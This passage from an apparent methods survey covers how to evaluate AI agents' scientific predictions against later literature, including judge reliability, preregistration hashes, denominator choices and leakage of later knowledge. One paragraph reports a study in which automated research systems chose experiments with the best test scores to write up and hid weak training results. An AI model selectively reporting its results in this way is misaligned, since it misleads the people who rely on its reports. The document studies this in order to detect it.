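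The format of the questions probably helps too. If one paper reports ammonia on a planet and another reports none, one may well be wrong, and a later paper that settles the matter will often overturn a claim. A broad question about how clouds form has no such claim to overturn. The 13% is a sign that the program finds real disputes, but it isn't a fair measure of how much more foresight this system has than the model alone.

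#### The same test at four cutoffs

Mao then repeated the comparison with cutoffs in 2010, 2015, 2020 and 2024, using about 50 questions per system each time, 798 in all. The scoring period was four years, except for the last cutoff, where it ran from 2025 to June 2026. GPT-4.1 can't have been trained on any papers from that last period. The table gives the share of questions answered, with the number of refuted premises in brackets.

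| System | 2010 | 2015 | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random templates | 12% (1) | 6% (1) | 4% (0) | 6% (0) |
| Model alone | 22% (2) | 12% (0) | 10% (0) | 16% (0) |
| Structure only | 10% (0) | 6% (0) | 16% (0) | 4% (0) |
| Structure plus model | 31% (6) | 26% (3) | 34% (6) | 32% (5) |

If structure plus model had relied on memory, it should have done worse at the 2024 cutoff. It did about as well as before, with 32% answered and five premises refuted, so GPT-4.1 can't have been recalling the papers that scored it. Mao points out that the contradictions for this cutoff come from abstracts published between 2019 and 2024, so the model may still have seen one of them resolved in early 2024. This is a much smaller problem than if it had read papers from the whole scoring period.

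The model alone didn't get worse either. Later papers answered 16% of its questions after the end of its training data and about 15% before. Mao concludes that its answered rate never depended much on memory, because it asked about topics that were already popular, which required no knowledge of the future. That is plausible, but 16% is only eight of 50 questions, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 29%, so the rate could have halved without this test detecting it. Later papers refuted only two of the model's premises, both at the 2010 cutoff. Its training data certainly covered what happened after that date, but two cases are too few to show anything.

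In the repeat, the structure-only system answered fewer questions than the model alone at three of the four cutoffs, and its overall rate was about 9% against the model's 15%. That was hardly better than the 7% for random templates, and the system had no premises refuted. Mao still concludes that the signal of foresight survives in a system with no language model. The 125-question run supports that conclusion, but the four-cutoff run mostly doesn't. In both runs, contradictions and a model together did better than either alone.

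Mao also takes the wording of the model's questions as a sign of leakage, suggesting that the model had picked up phrasing from later papers it had read. On a scale where 1 means identical, the questions' average similarity to the closest later paper was 0.722, compared with 0.622 for random templates. But high similarity is poor evidence that a model has seen later papers, because the structure-only templates, which can't learn phrasing, scored 0.721 in the same run.

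### How far to trust the judge

Every rate in the larger runs is based on labels that GPT-4.1 assigned from eight abstracts, and no person checked those labels. Mao tested the judge on a sample of 90 questions.

The judge might have called a question engaged whenever the papers were about the right topic, so Mao gave it each question with the papers found for a different question. Engagement fell from 74% to 20%, so the judge clearly does more than recognise exoplanet papers, but it still makes errors. These weren't spread evenly. For the contradiction questions that GPT-4.1 had worded, engagement fell from 12 of 16 to 1 of 16, while for the citation leaders it fell only from 11 of 16 to 5 of 16. Vague questions are easier to match with unrelated papers, so this judge scores the systems that write them too generously.

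Rerunning the judge with identical settings changed 3–7% of the labels for what happened to the question. Changes to the instructions had larger effects. The judge had been relying partly on what the label names suggested. When Mao kept the definitions but replaced the names with neutral codes, such as L1 for "answered", the results were noticeably different and the judge never used the code for "posed but open".

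To compare raters, Mao uses Cohen's kappa (κ), a measure of how much more often two raters agree than they would by chance. Plain percentages can mislead here. If two raters each give the same label to 90% of questions, picked at random without reading them, they will still agree on 82%. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is calculated from how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. There is no accepted pass mark. On one common scale, values up to 0.20 are "slight" and values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate", but the scale's inventors based those boundaries on personal opinion.

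A professional annotation team and the evidence-graph system's first author, a non-expert, independently labelled the 90 questions without knowing which system had written each one. They gave the same label a little over 40% of the time. Chance alone would have produced about 30% agreement, so kappa was only 0.17 for both the questions and the premises.

GPT-4.1 agreed with the professional team slightly better than the other human did, with a kappa of 0.26. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.21. The two newer models agreed much more with each other, giving the same label to 67 of the 90 questions (74%, against about 36% expected by chance), for a kappa of 0.60. An evaluator who checked the judge only against another model would have thought it fairly reliable. The models may share tendencies that have little to do with whether a paper answers a question.

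Mao blames the labels more than the raters. "Substantially settles" is vague, and a specialist may demand more evidence than an outsider before using it. As the 2025 papers on HD 209458 b show, choosing a label can be hard even with the full texts, and the judge sees only abstracts. Mao plans a new version that has fewer labels and uses conditions a reader can check, and wants to measure agreement between people before testing any model against it.

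For now, the 39% figure is the share of questions that GPT-4.1 judged to be answered. Mao argues that comparisons between systems are safer than absolute rates, provided that the same judge scores them all. Mao also had two older models, GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, score 40 questions from each of four systems. All three judges found that later papers answered more questions from structure plus model than from the model alone. Only GPT-4.1 found that structure only beat the model alone, because the other two judged that none of the questions from either system had been answered. These results offer some reassurance about the main comparison, but all three judges are OpenAI models, and the human study showed that agreement between models is weak evidence. The 90 questions with human labels can't settle the ranking, because Mao balanced that sample across labels, which removes most of the difference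 between systems.

It would help if somebody else ran the test, because Mao is the paper's only author, comes from the group that built the evidence-graph system, and settled the final labels for its ten questions. To Mao's credit, the paper discloses this, and the annotation team worked for a fixed fee under a published promise that nobody would adjust its labels to match a model's.

### Two hundred questions for 2031

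On 17 August 2026, Mao froze 200 new questions, 50 from each of four automatic systems, based on 9,133 papers published from 2015 up to that day. The files are public, with digital fingerprints that would no longer match if anyone changed a word. The questions will be scored against papers published from 2027 to 2030. The gap of four and a half months before 2027 is meant to exclude papers that were already on their way to publication. Mao has also fixed the searches that will collect the later papers, and nobody may run them before 2031. The rules allow one change. If the new labels are ready and people agree on them well enough, the results must appear under both the old labels and the new.

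Using papers from 2027 removes the two kinds of hindsight that the 2020 test couldn't exclude, because no model that existed in August 2026 can have read them and no editor could have known then how a dispute would end. The problems with the labels will remain unless the new ones turn out better, and the sample may be too small. At the 2024 cutoff, structure plus model had five premises refuted and the model alone had none, out of 50 questions each. The same result in the new test would narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance (p ≈ 0.06).

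## Stating the prediction so that later papers can decide it

Nobody can score a claim that an agent makes today until later literature exists. An evaluator can record the claim now and wait, or can test the agent instead by limiting it to literature from before a past cutoff and counting how many of its predictions came true. A good result on that test is not support for a particular new claim.

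If 12% of an agent's predictions came true at past cutoffs, against a base rate of 1%, its record would be excellent, but any one new claim would probably still go unconfirmed. Even the 12% applies only if the new claim resembles the old ones, and a claim bold enough to announce as a discovery may not. A record built from safe claims overstates the odds for a novel one. *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale* (Jansen, Clark and colleagues, 2026) used one language model to read AI papers and propose general laws, and a second to derive predictions from each law and check them against papers from the next six months. When the first model was asked for accurate laws, later results supported about 90% of the predictions that had been tested. When it was asked for novel laws, the figure was 61%, although it had put their chance of being true at 76%.

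Freezing a prediction and waiting for later papers tests the claim itself, but it is slow. By the time anyone scores Mao's frozen astronomy questions, the systems that wrote them will be long out of date.

### Four ways to state a prediction

In either test, the value of a hit depends on how the prediction is worded. Almost any paper on fish oil and blood vessels would seem to support the vague hypothesis that fish oil may play a role in circulatory disorders, and no paper could refute it. The table uses Swanson's example to restate this hypothesis in four forms.

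| Form | Wording | Hit | Refutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair of concepts | Fish oil – Raynaud's syndrome | a later paper connects the two | none possible |
| Typed, directed relation | Fish oil reduces Raynaud's attacks | a study finds fewer attacks | a study finds no reduction |
| Full hypothesis | Among people with primary Raynaud's, more of those taking fish oil than of those taking olive oil get through a cold test without an attack | a controlled comparison finds this | the comparison finds no difference, or the reverse |
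| Question with a contestable premise | Does thick blood cause Raynaud's attacks or merely accompany them, as tested by thinning the blood? | a study settles it either way | of the premise: thinner blood leaves the attacks unchanged |

Programs for literature-based discovery usually return pairs of concepts. *LION LBD* (Pyysalo, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes a system for cancer research that ranks concepts by how strongly papers connect them, for instance by how often two names appear in the same sentence. Later papers can't show that a pair is false, because even a paper reporting that fish oil does nothing for Raynaud's would connect the two and count as a hit. They could contradict a directed relation, such as "fish oil relieves Raynaud's", but that still leaves open which patients benefit, at what dose and compared with what.

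A full hypothesis fills those gaps. In *Continuous Knowledge Metabolism*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026) made their system include a baseline and an expected observation in every hypothesis. Jansen and colleagues use a stricter format, which lists the measurements researchers normally use to test each prediction, the comparison a paper must report to count as a test, and what would support or contradict the prediction. For fish oil, the required comparison could be a group taking a different oil, in which case a study that gave everyone fish oil would not count for or against the prediction.

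The 1989 trial would score differently under each form. It is a clear hit for the pair. For the full hypothesis, the result (5 of 11 patients against 1 of 9) is in the predicted direction, but chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in eight. The criteria should therefore also specify how strong the evidence must be. If the hypothesis had named secondary Raynaud's instead of primary, the trial would have counted against it. The trial wouldn't settle the question in the last row, because fish oil might help for some reason other than thinner blood.

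A question needs a premise that could be false and an answer that somebody could find. Mao's log of edits includes some questions that had neither as first written. One was based on the assumption that a planet's winds change with height, when the real puzzle was why measurements of wind speed disagreed. Another was whether a detection was robust to biases of more than a factor of ten, although a bias that large would mean the detection wasn't robust.

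Whether predictions are stated as hypotheses or questions can also change which agents look good. In Tao and colleagues' test, hypotheses prompted by conflicting findings came true 0.8% of the time, against 3.8% for those prompted by several papers reaching similar conclusions. In Mao's test, conflicting findings led to the best questions. The tests cover different fields and use different scoring, but the results probably also differ partly because a hypothesis about a dispute must predict which side later papers will support, while a question can score well whichever side they support.

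An evaluator needs a category for predictions that nobody tested, besides hits and refutations. Published refutations are scarce because journals favour positive results and researchers often leave negative ones unpublished, a bias that *Dead Science Walking* (2026) reviews. The absence of a refutation is therefore weak evidence for a prediction, and the 90% for Jansen and colleagues' accurate laws is probably somewhat too high.

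### Why vague predictions score well

When the matching rule is loose, more papers can satisfy a vague prediction. *DiscoveryRSI* (2026) counts a later paper if it offers an experimental design, a comparison, a measurement or a gap in the evidence that is relevant to the hypothesis. The paper fairly calls this "inspiration", but it would be a mistake to treat it as confirmation, because a study can be relevant to a hypothesis that it shows to be false.

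Even a stricter rule can accept a vaguely worded prediction. To count a hit, Tao and colleagues' judge model had to find the same problem, a similar method and a similar predicted result in a later paper. One hypothesis they display as a hit predicted that a new way of training language models on human feedback would combine several existing techniques and be more stable than standard methods. A paper published 15 months later combined similar techniques. The hypothesis doesn't include a dataset, measure of stability or size of improvement. Papers that introduce a method nearly always report that it beats the standard ones, so it is hard to imagine a published paper that would have refuted the hypothesis.

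Vague predictions aren't always more likely to count as matches. Jiang counted a match whenever the embeddings of an idea and a later paper were similar enough. At a similarity threshold of 0.93 or lower, almost every idea matched something, and the two systems tested looked about equal. At 0.96, 81% of the ideas from the system that looked up papers still matched, compared with 42% from the one that didn't, and proposals for "holistic frameworks" tended to match nothing. Results reported at only one threshold may mostly reflect the choice of threshold.

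Mao scores specificity directly. A question earns one point for naming a particular planet or star, one for a measurable claim, such as the amount of a gas, and one for wording that separates two explanations ("or an artifact of") or specifies a test. The adjusted score is the average, over all questions, of:

outcome weight × (specificity points ÷ 3)

The weight is 1 for an answered question, 0.5 for a partially addressed one, 0.25 for one that others posed but left open, and 0 for the rest. An answered question with all three points scores 1, while a broad, partially addressed question with one point scores about 0.17. On this measure, the model alone, which had come first on engagement, scored 0.18–0.23, random templates scored 0.24–0.26, and the systems that started from contradictions scored 0.34–0.43.

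The points are easy to game because a program awards them for names and phrases. A template that always includes "as tested by" gets a point every time, as Mao acknowledges. A prediction can also be specific but safe, such as "aspirin will lower fever in adults over 40."

### What belongs in the denominator

Leaving failures out of the denominator can raise the hit rate, even without dishonesty. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) describes how Google's hypothesis-generating system proposed existing drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia. Cancer specialists chose five of the 30 top-ranked candidates for laboratory tests, and three of those inhibited leukaemia cells. In a second round, experts chose three more candidates, and one worked.

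Three out of five is a success rate for the system and the specialists together. Nobody tested the other 25 candidates, so the system's own rate in the first round could be anywhere from 10% to 93%. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) suggests a suitably narrow claim, that Co-Scientist generated candidates and *selected* ones were active in particular cell lines under expert guidance. An evaluator should record who removed which predictions and why, and score the full list as well as the selected part.

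Agents also select which results to report. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied two systems that run machine learning experiments and write papers about them. They took five finished experiments and reversed the order of the final test scores, so that the ones with the worst training results appeared to do best. Both systems still tended to choose experiments with high test scores for the paper. A language model that checked for this and similar faults did barely better than chance when it saw only the finished papers (51% accuracy), but reached 74% with the logs and code. To check a list of predictions for this kind of selection, a reader likewise needs the log of everything the agent generated.

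A developer should also report the share of all predictions that later papers supported, including untested ones, alongside the share of tested predictions they supported. Later papers had evidence on only 6% of the predictions from Jansen and colleagues' novel laws and supported 61% of those, which suggests that roughly 4% of all the predictions found support. For the accurate laws, 90% of tested predictions found support, but by the same calculation only about 22% of all predictions did.

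Everything counted in a prediction must be of the same kind. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) discusses an early AI screening of 700 mathematical conjectures that a database listed as open. The system addressed 13 of them, but for eight of these it had found an existing solution in the literature, and only five solutions seemed new. Nobody had checked that all 700 were really open either, so neither 13 out of 700 nor 5 out of 700 is a success rate for solving open problems.

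Near-duplicate predictions can distort the count in either direction. When Pyysalo and colleagues looked up genes associated with a form of cell death, an early version of their system listed the human, mouse and rat versions of one gene separately, so one lucky guess could have produced three hits. Jansen and colleagues found that a language model working from memory soon produced only duplicates when given the same query repeatedly. An evaluator should merge duplicates before looking at the later literature, since somebody who knows the results could merge the misses and leave the hits separate. If an agent revises a hypothesis over several rounds, the evaluator should count the versions as one prediction and set a rule beforehand for which version to score.

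The evaluator must also fix the ranking, the number of predictions to score and the way of averaging in advance. Crichton, Baker and colleagues tested many ranking methods on five of Swanson's links in *Supplementary Document for 'Neural networks for open and closed Literature-based discovery'*. One standard method placed the right answer at a median rank of 6 but a mean rank of about 3,180, because it did well on most of the links and very badly on the rest. The method with the best median (4) had a mean of about 3,720, and the one with the best mean (about 1,010) had a median of about 18. A developer who could choose between the median and the mean afterwards could make either of these last two methods the winner.

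### The chance of at least one hit

Some evaluators report how often an agent gets at least one hit per topic. If each guess has a chance p of coming true, it fails with chance 1 − p. If the guesses are independent, all n of them fail with chance (1 − p)ⁿ, so:

chance of at least one hit = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each guess independently has a 3% chance of succeeding by chance, an agent that makes 17 guesses has about a 40% chance of at least one success. With 100 guesses, the chance is 95%. "Found at least one" is therefore weak evidence unless the reader also knows how many guesses the agent made and how often such guesses succeed by chance.

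Tao and colleagues report that their system had at least one hit on 72% of topics, against 30% for a simpler method. The system made about 17 guesses per topic with a hit rate of 5.8%, and the simpler method made about 14 with a hit rate of 3.0%. From these numbers, the formula predicts 64% and 34%, fairly close to the reported results. The system did better than the simpler method, but even with a hit on 72% of topics, about 16 in 17 of its guesses were wrong.

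The formula can also be used to estimate the hit rate per idea from the the chance that at least one idea in a set is a hit. *Sci-Reasoning* (Liu, Harmon and Zhang, 2026) gave models the earlier work behind each of 77 conference papers and asked for ten ideas. For the best model, at least one of the ten matched the real paper 49% of the time. If the ideas were independent, that is about 6.6% per idea. Ideas from one model about one topic are probably similar, in which case hits cluster and the true rate per idea is higher.

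### Freezing the list in practice

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a string of 64 characters, a kind of fingerprint. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody can work back from the string to the file. An evaluator can use this to prove that a list hasn't changed:

1. Put everything in one file: every prediction with its rank, the criteria for hits and refutations, the cutoff, the scoring period and the matching rule. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) adds the exact model, its settings and the full text of the prompts.
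2. Compute the fingerprint and leave the file alone. Corrections go in a new file with its own fingerprint.
3. Post the fingerprint somewhere that records the date independently.
4. After the scoring period, publish the file, so that anyone can recompute the fingerprint and compare.

People get the second and third steps wrong. *LuthorSQL* (2026), a paper on database queries, filled in a placeholder in one of its plans after hashing it, so the fingerprint no longer matched. It also kept its plans in a private repository and added one of them together with the results. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) acknowledges that it also relies on local records. *Layered Mutability* (2026) calls a plan of this kind "self-asserted", because the only evidence for its date comes from the people who benefit from that date. Registries such as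 OSF and AsPredicted, or a public timestamp service such as OpenTimestamps, solve this problem.

The list itself can stay secret until scoring. If it were published, as Mao's was, scientists who read a prediction might decide to test it and so help produce the hit. But if the list is short, an outsider could hash every plausible version until one matched the published hash. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a contest for AI forecasters, prevents this by having each agent add a long random secret to its predictions before hashing them, then reveal the secret and the predictions after the deadline.

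A fingerprint shows that a file existed by a certain date, but not that it was the only one. Somebody could freeze fifty lists and later reveal only the best, which is the denominator problem again. The evaluator should therefore announce beforehand how many lists there are. For a past cutoff, the fingerprint proves even less, because the later papers were already published when the evaluator made it.

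## Keeping later knowledge away from the agent

Later knowledge can leak in through the documents the agent reads, the people who choose its topics and the language model it runs on.

### Search tools and their dates

Many evaluators let an agent search the web and rely on the search engine's date filter to hide newer pages. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested this approach on 393 forecasting questions with known answers, such as whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. They searched Google for pages from before the day each question opened, and about a third of the results contained newer information. For 71% of the questions, at least one page gave a strong clue, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer. DuckDuckGo's filter did worse, at 81% and 55%. A language model scored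 the pages, and it agreed with human readers on 76% of a sample.

The leaks had four main causes:

- Somebody had updated an old page. A missile database from 2017 listed launches up to 2023.
- The page showed newer material beside the main text. An article from 2016 came with a snippet about a launch in December 2023.
- The stated date was wrong. A page supposedly last updated in 2020 mentioned that Finland joined NATO in 2023.
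- Something was missing. A timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which answers the question of whether there would be one by 2024.

Journal websites probably leak in similar ways, since the page for an old paper often lists newer papers that cite it.

Such leaks can improve a score a lot. El Lahib and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. On 93 questions, a language model scored 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that contained strong clues. The researchers picked questions for which some page gave away the answer, so the average effect in an ordinary test would be smaller.

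Today's search engines can reveal later knowledge even when every page is correctly dated, because they rank old pages using what people have learned since. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018. The results prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with the pandemic. Similarly, an agent searching old papers on a disease might find the one that later proved important at the top of the list. Ranking documents by simple word counts, or with software from before the cutoff, avoids this problem but gives the agent worse search results.

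### An offline snapshot

El Lahib and colleagues recommend replacing live search with a frozen snapshot of dated documents. *Proof of Time* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests agents this way. The agents predict which of four new papers will get the most citations, which award a paper will win, what a professor will work on next and how well AI models will score on benchmarks. Each agent works in a sandbox with no network connection, where it can use a command line, Python and a text editor on a set of read-only files. Every question comes with a list of the files the agent had. With up to 50 messages per question, agents did about ten percentage points better on citations than the same models answering without tools or files, but hardly better on awards.

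Cutting off the network stops the agent from finding later information with a search engine, but that information can still get into the files themselves in several ways.

#### Citation counts

*Proof of Time* usually uses a January 2025 cutoff, but according to its main text, the citation counts in the agents' files date from October 2025. An appendix describes evidence collected at the cutoff, so the main text may be wrong. An agent could learn from October counts which older papers had attracted attention during 2025, and so which topics were doing well. An evaluator can avoid this by counting only citations from papers published by the cutoff. Other figures can also change after the cutoff. Paleka and colleagues point out that Enron revised its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and that many financial databases no longer include the original numbers.

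#### Preprints and coarse dates

Scientists often post a preprint months before a journal or conference publishes the paper. An evaluator who uses the official publication date may then count a finding as later literature even though the agent could have read it before the cutoff. For example, *Proof of Time* treats papers from NAACL 2025, a conference on language processing, as later papers, but they were submitted in autumn 2024, so some were probably online before January 2025. A paper dated before the cutoff can also contain later knowledge, because a preprint server may show the date of the first version but deliver a revision made years later. An evaluator should date each finding by its earliest public version and give the agent the version that was online at the cutoff.

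Some records date documents too imprecisely to show whether they appeared before the cutoff. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM on texts meant to date from 1913 or earlier. Library records for journals sometimes gave the year the series began, so much later volumes got in, and the model learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964. If a record gives only the year 2020, the safe rule is to assume 31 December when deciding whether the agent may read the document, and 1 January when deciding whether it belongs in the answer key.

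#### Vocabularies and knowledge graphs

Programs for literature-based discovery usually need a list of concepts, and some also use a knowledge graph, a network of concepts joined by known relations. A list or graph compiled after the cutoff can reveal which diseases and molecules scientists later thought worth naming, even when every paper in the collection predates the cutoff. The stop list from 2000 in Preiss and Stevenson's test was a mild case of this problem.

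Summaries can also leak later knowledge. The files in *Proof of Time* include keywords for each professor's research, which a language model wrote from earlier papers only. If the model had read the professor's later papers in training, it may have stressed the topics that became important. To prevent leaks from vocabularies and knowledge graphs, testers can use the vocabulary edition that was current at the cutoff and rebuild the graphs from dated papers. Luo and colleagues went further and built their own tokenizer, the list of word fragments a language model reads and writes, because an existing one would have contained fragments of modern words.

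### People who know how things turned out

An evaluator can give away the answer by choosing the question. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. Anyone scoring it in 2025 must already know the answer, and she would not have turned 100 until 2026, so the answer has to be no. This kind of reasoning could settle at least 3.8% of the questions in one published forecasting set and at least 10% in another.

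Questions written from later news can also hint at what happened. One asked whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. A question about an obscure protein has a similar problem if a scientific evaluator chose the protein because it later became a drug target.

Evaluators can keep later knowledge from influencing their choice of topics by choosing at random, as Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt did with diseases, or by a rule that uses only the earlier literature. They should keep the topics on which nothing happened after the cutoff. Mao chose exoplanets partly because a new telescope had begun sending data, which does not meet this standard, although the choice affected all the systems in that test.

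### What the model already knows

None of these precautions removes what the language model learned in training. Developers usually state a training cutoff, but Paleka and colleagues warn that it is guidance for users and not a guarantee. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o from August 2024 gave its cutoff as October 2023 and, when asked, could not identify a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in 2023. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. Newspapers had already discussed in October that the two might meet in November, so the answer could have been a guess and doesn't prove leakage.

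After the main training, developers train a model further on example conversations and people's ratings of its answers, which they may collect after the stated cutoff. The standing instructions that a company adds to every conversation can also contain later information. Anthropic's chatbot had a training cutoff of November 2024, but its instructions reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025.

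#### Choosing the cutoff

The model's release date is the safer cutoff, provided the evaluator uses a fixed version and leaves out the company's standing instructions. By this standard, even Mao's cutoff at the end of 2024 was slightly early, because OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025.

The disadvantage is that little literature has appeared since the release of any recent model. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for example, has a stated training cutoff of 31 August 2025 and came out in December 2025. The timeline shows the later literature available by December 2026 for three possible cutoffs. Each symbol represents two months of papers: x for those the model could have read in training, ? for those published between the stated cutoff and the release, and o for those published after the release.

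```
Papers published in:    2021   2022   2023   2024   2025   2026
Cutoff: December 2020   xxxxxx xxxxxx xxxxxx xxxxxx xxxx?? oooooo
Cutoff: August 2025                                     ?? oooooo
Cutoff: December 2025                                      oooooo
```

The earliest cutoff gives scientists six years to follow up an idea, but the model could have read most of the results. Scoring only the papers from 2026 wouldn't fix this, because the model would still know about five years of work leading up to them. The latest cutoff is safe but leaves only one year for follow-up, and Mao recommends at least four. Four safe years would require a model dating from December 2022, the month after ChatGPT appeared, and testing a model that old would reveal little about current agents. An early cutoff also makes web search more likely to leak later information. In El Lahib and colleagues' audit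 of Google, 46% of pages leaked for questions from 2021, compared with 27% for questions from 2025.

*Proof of Time* accepted a greater risk that models had seen post-cutoff work in training, in exchange for more test data. For GPT-5.2, Ye and colleagues moved the cutoff to 1 September 2025, one day after the stated end of its training data. They kept the January 2025 cutoff for the other models, all of which were released after that month.

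### Telling the model to ignore later knowledge

An evaluator who needs an early cutoff can tell the model the cutoff date and instruct it to use nothing newer. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, measured how much leakage remains after this instruction. They gave three language models 1,942 yes-or-no forecasting questions whose outcomes the models could have read about in training. They then split each model's explanation into single claims, looked up when each claim first became public, and counted the claim as leakage if that date fell after the cutoff.

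Some claims affect the forecast more than others, so Zhang and colleagues give each a weight, its Shapley value. This is the average change in the forecast score when the claim is added to the others, taken over every order in which the claims could be added. Ignoring plus and minus signs:

leakage = total weight of leaked claims ÷ total weight of all claims

If three claims have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and only the second leaks, leakage is 30%.

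With the instruction alone, leakage was between 1.0% and 5.2%. On 827 newer questions, whose outcomes none of the models could have known, it was at most 0.6%, so the measure rarely produces false positives. Some leakage therefore remains with the instruction, but we can't tell how much the instruction helped because every method in the study included a date limit. Leakage was much higher when the answer was a well-known fact: it was 58.5% when one of the models, Qwen3.5-35B, predicted what basketball players' next contracts would pay.

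Zhang and colleagues compared the instruction with three other methods. One adds a review in which the model corrects itself, and another adds date-filtered web search. The third, their own system TimeSPEC, combines search with a check of every claim. It removes the claims that leak, searches again for older evidence, and makes the final forecast from only the question and the remaining claims. Each cell of the table gives leakage and then accuracy (1 minus the Brier score, so always answering 50% would score 75%).

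| Method | Qwen3.5-35B | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 5.2% / 80.5% | 2.7% / 86.8% | 1.0% / 83.9% |
| Self-review | 1.6% / 79.9% | 1.7% / 86.8% | 0.8% / 84.0% |
| Date-filtered search | 13.1% / 85.4% | 8.9% / 87.8% | 4.7% / 84.2% |
| TimeSPEC | 1.8% / 83.9% | 1.0% / 87.4% | 0.8% / 83.9% |

Date-filtered search raised both accuracy and leakage for all three models. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that search improved their forecasting. On the newer questions, leakage with search was 17–19%, which must have come mostly from the retrieved pages because the models couldn't have learned the outcomes in training. TimeSPEC removed most of the leakage and kept part of the gain in accuracy for two of the models.

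#### Training a model to respect a date

In *TEMPO*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tried to train models not to use later knowledge. They trained two Qwen models to list dated evidence before making a prediction. In each training step, the model writes several answers to the same question. If any answer contains a leaked claim, the rewards depend only on leakage. An answer with n leaked claims gets a reward of e^(−0.5n), which is 1 for none, 0.61 for one and 0.37 for two. The model is rewarded for accuracy only when none of the answers contains a leaked claim. This is meant to stop it from accepting a little leakage to make better predictions.

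The test tasks were to rank five companies by their share returns over the six months from December 2019, to predict basketball salaries and to predict court decisions. The table gives the unweighted percentage of claims that leaked, followed by a score from 0 to 1. The last column covers recent cases whose outcomes couldn't have been available to the untrained models.

| Model and task | Instruction only | Date-filtered search | TimeSPEC | TEMPO | Recent cases |
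|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, shares | 5.4% / 0.58 | 9.8% / 0.58 | 1.7% / 0.52 | 2.5% / 0.63 | 0.7% / 0.48 |
| Qwen3-30B, salaries | 8.1% / 0.61 | 18.2% / 0.75 | 2.6% / 0.64 | 3.7% / 0.66 | 0.6% / 0.45 |
| Qwen3-30B, courts | 2.2% / 0.76 | 3.2% / 0.88 | 0.1% / 0.82 | 0.7% / 0.80 | 0.0% / 0.71 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, shares | 12.7% / 0.69 | 6.8% / 0.60 | 1.5% / 0.59 | 2.4% / 0.63 | 0.2% / 0.50 |
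| Qwen3.5-35B, salaries | 11.9% / 0.56 | 3.7% / 0.78 | 0.7% / 0.66 | 1.7% / 0.63 | 0.4% / 0.55 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, courts | 2.1% / 0.68 | 4.0% / 0.89 | 0.8% / 0.81 | 0.6% / 0.74 | 0.0% / 0.65 |

TEMPO reduced leakage in all six cases. TimeSPEC reduced it further in five of them, but it needs searches and repeated checks for every question, while a trained model answers in a single pass. Search raised leakage in four cases and lowered it in two, so the effect in the earlier study doesn't always occur.

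The share returns give a reason to doubt that the leakage is gone. A score of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and both models scored about that on recent shares. In the earlier paper, Zhang and colleagues wrote that the pandemic drove the 2020 returns and that nobody could have foreseen this in December 2019. Yet the TEMPO models scored 0.63 on those returns. Zhang and Stadie credit this to real prediction from older evidence. But a model that remembers which retailer did well in the pandemic could rank it first and cite that retailer's online sales from 2019. None of its claims would contain leaked information, and the training would reward it.

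Both studies used forecasting tasks, and this problem is probably worse when the task is to find scientific links. Suppose a model has learned that fish oil helps with Raynaud's and has to argue for it from papers published before 1986. It can cite the old findings on blood viscosity, as Swanson did, and every claim will pass the check. Checking claims catches later facts that the model states, but misses those it uses only to choose which old papers to combine. The next section covers statistical ways to estimate how much later knowledge still gets through.

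### Models trained only on old text

The most direct way to keep later knowledge from the agent is to use a model trained only on text from before the cutoff. Several such models exist as of late 2026. The table gives Luo and colleagues' scores for five of them and an ordinary model on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions on which guessing gets about 25%.

| Model | Text up to | Parameters | ARC-Challenge |
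|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 1.2 billion | 22.0% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.3 billion | 22.9% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 27.9% |
| talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B (ordinary) | 2025 | 4 billion | 51.6% |

*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) adds Polish models trained on text from before 1918, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) adds one for Classical Chinese. ChronoGPT's yearly versions from 1999 to 2024, described in *Wieszcz-XIX*, may be the most useful for testing discovery claims in modern science. An evaluator could give the 2010 version the literature up to 2010 and score it against more than a decade of later papers. But the largest models with yearly cutoffs that Luo and colleagues list have only 4 billion parameters, so they are probably too weak to work as research agents.

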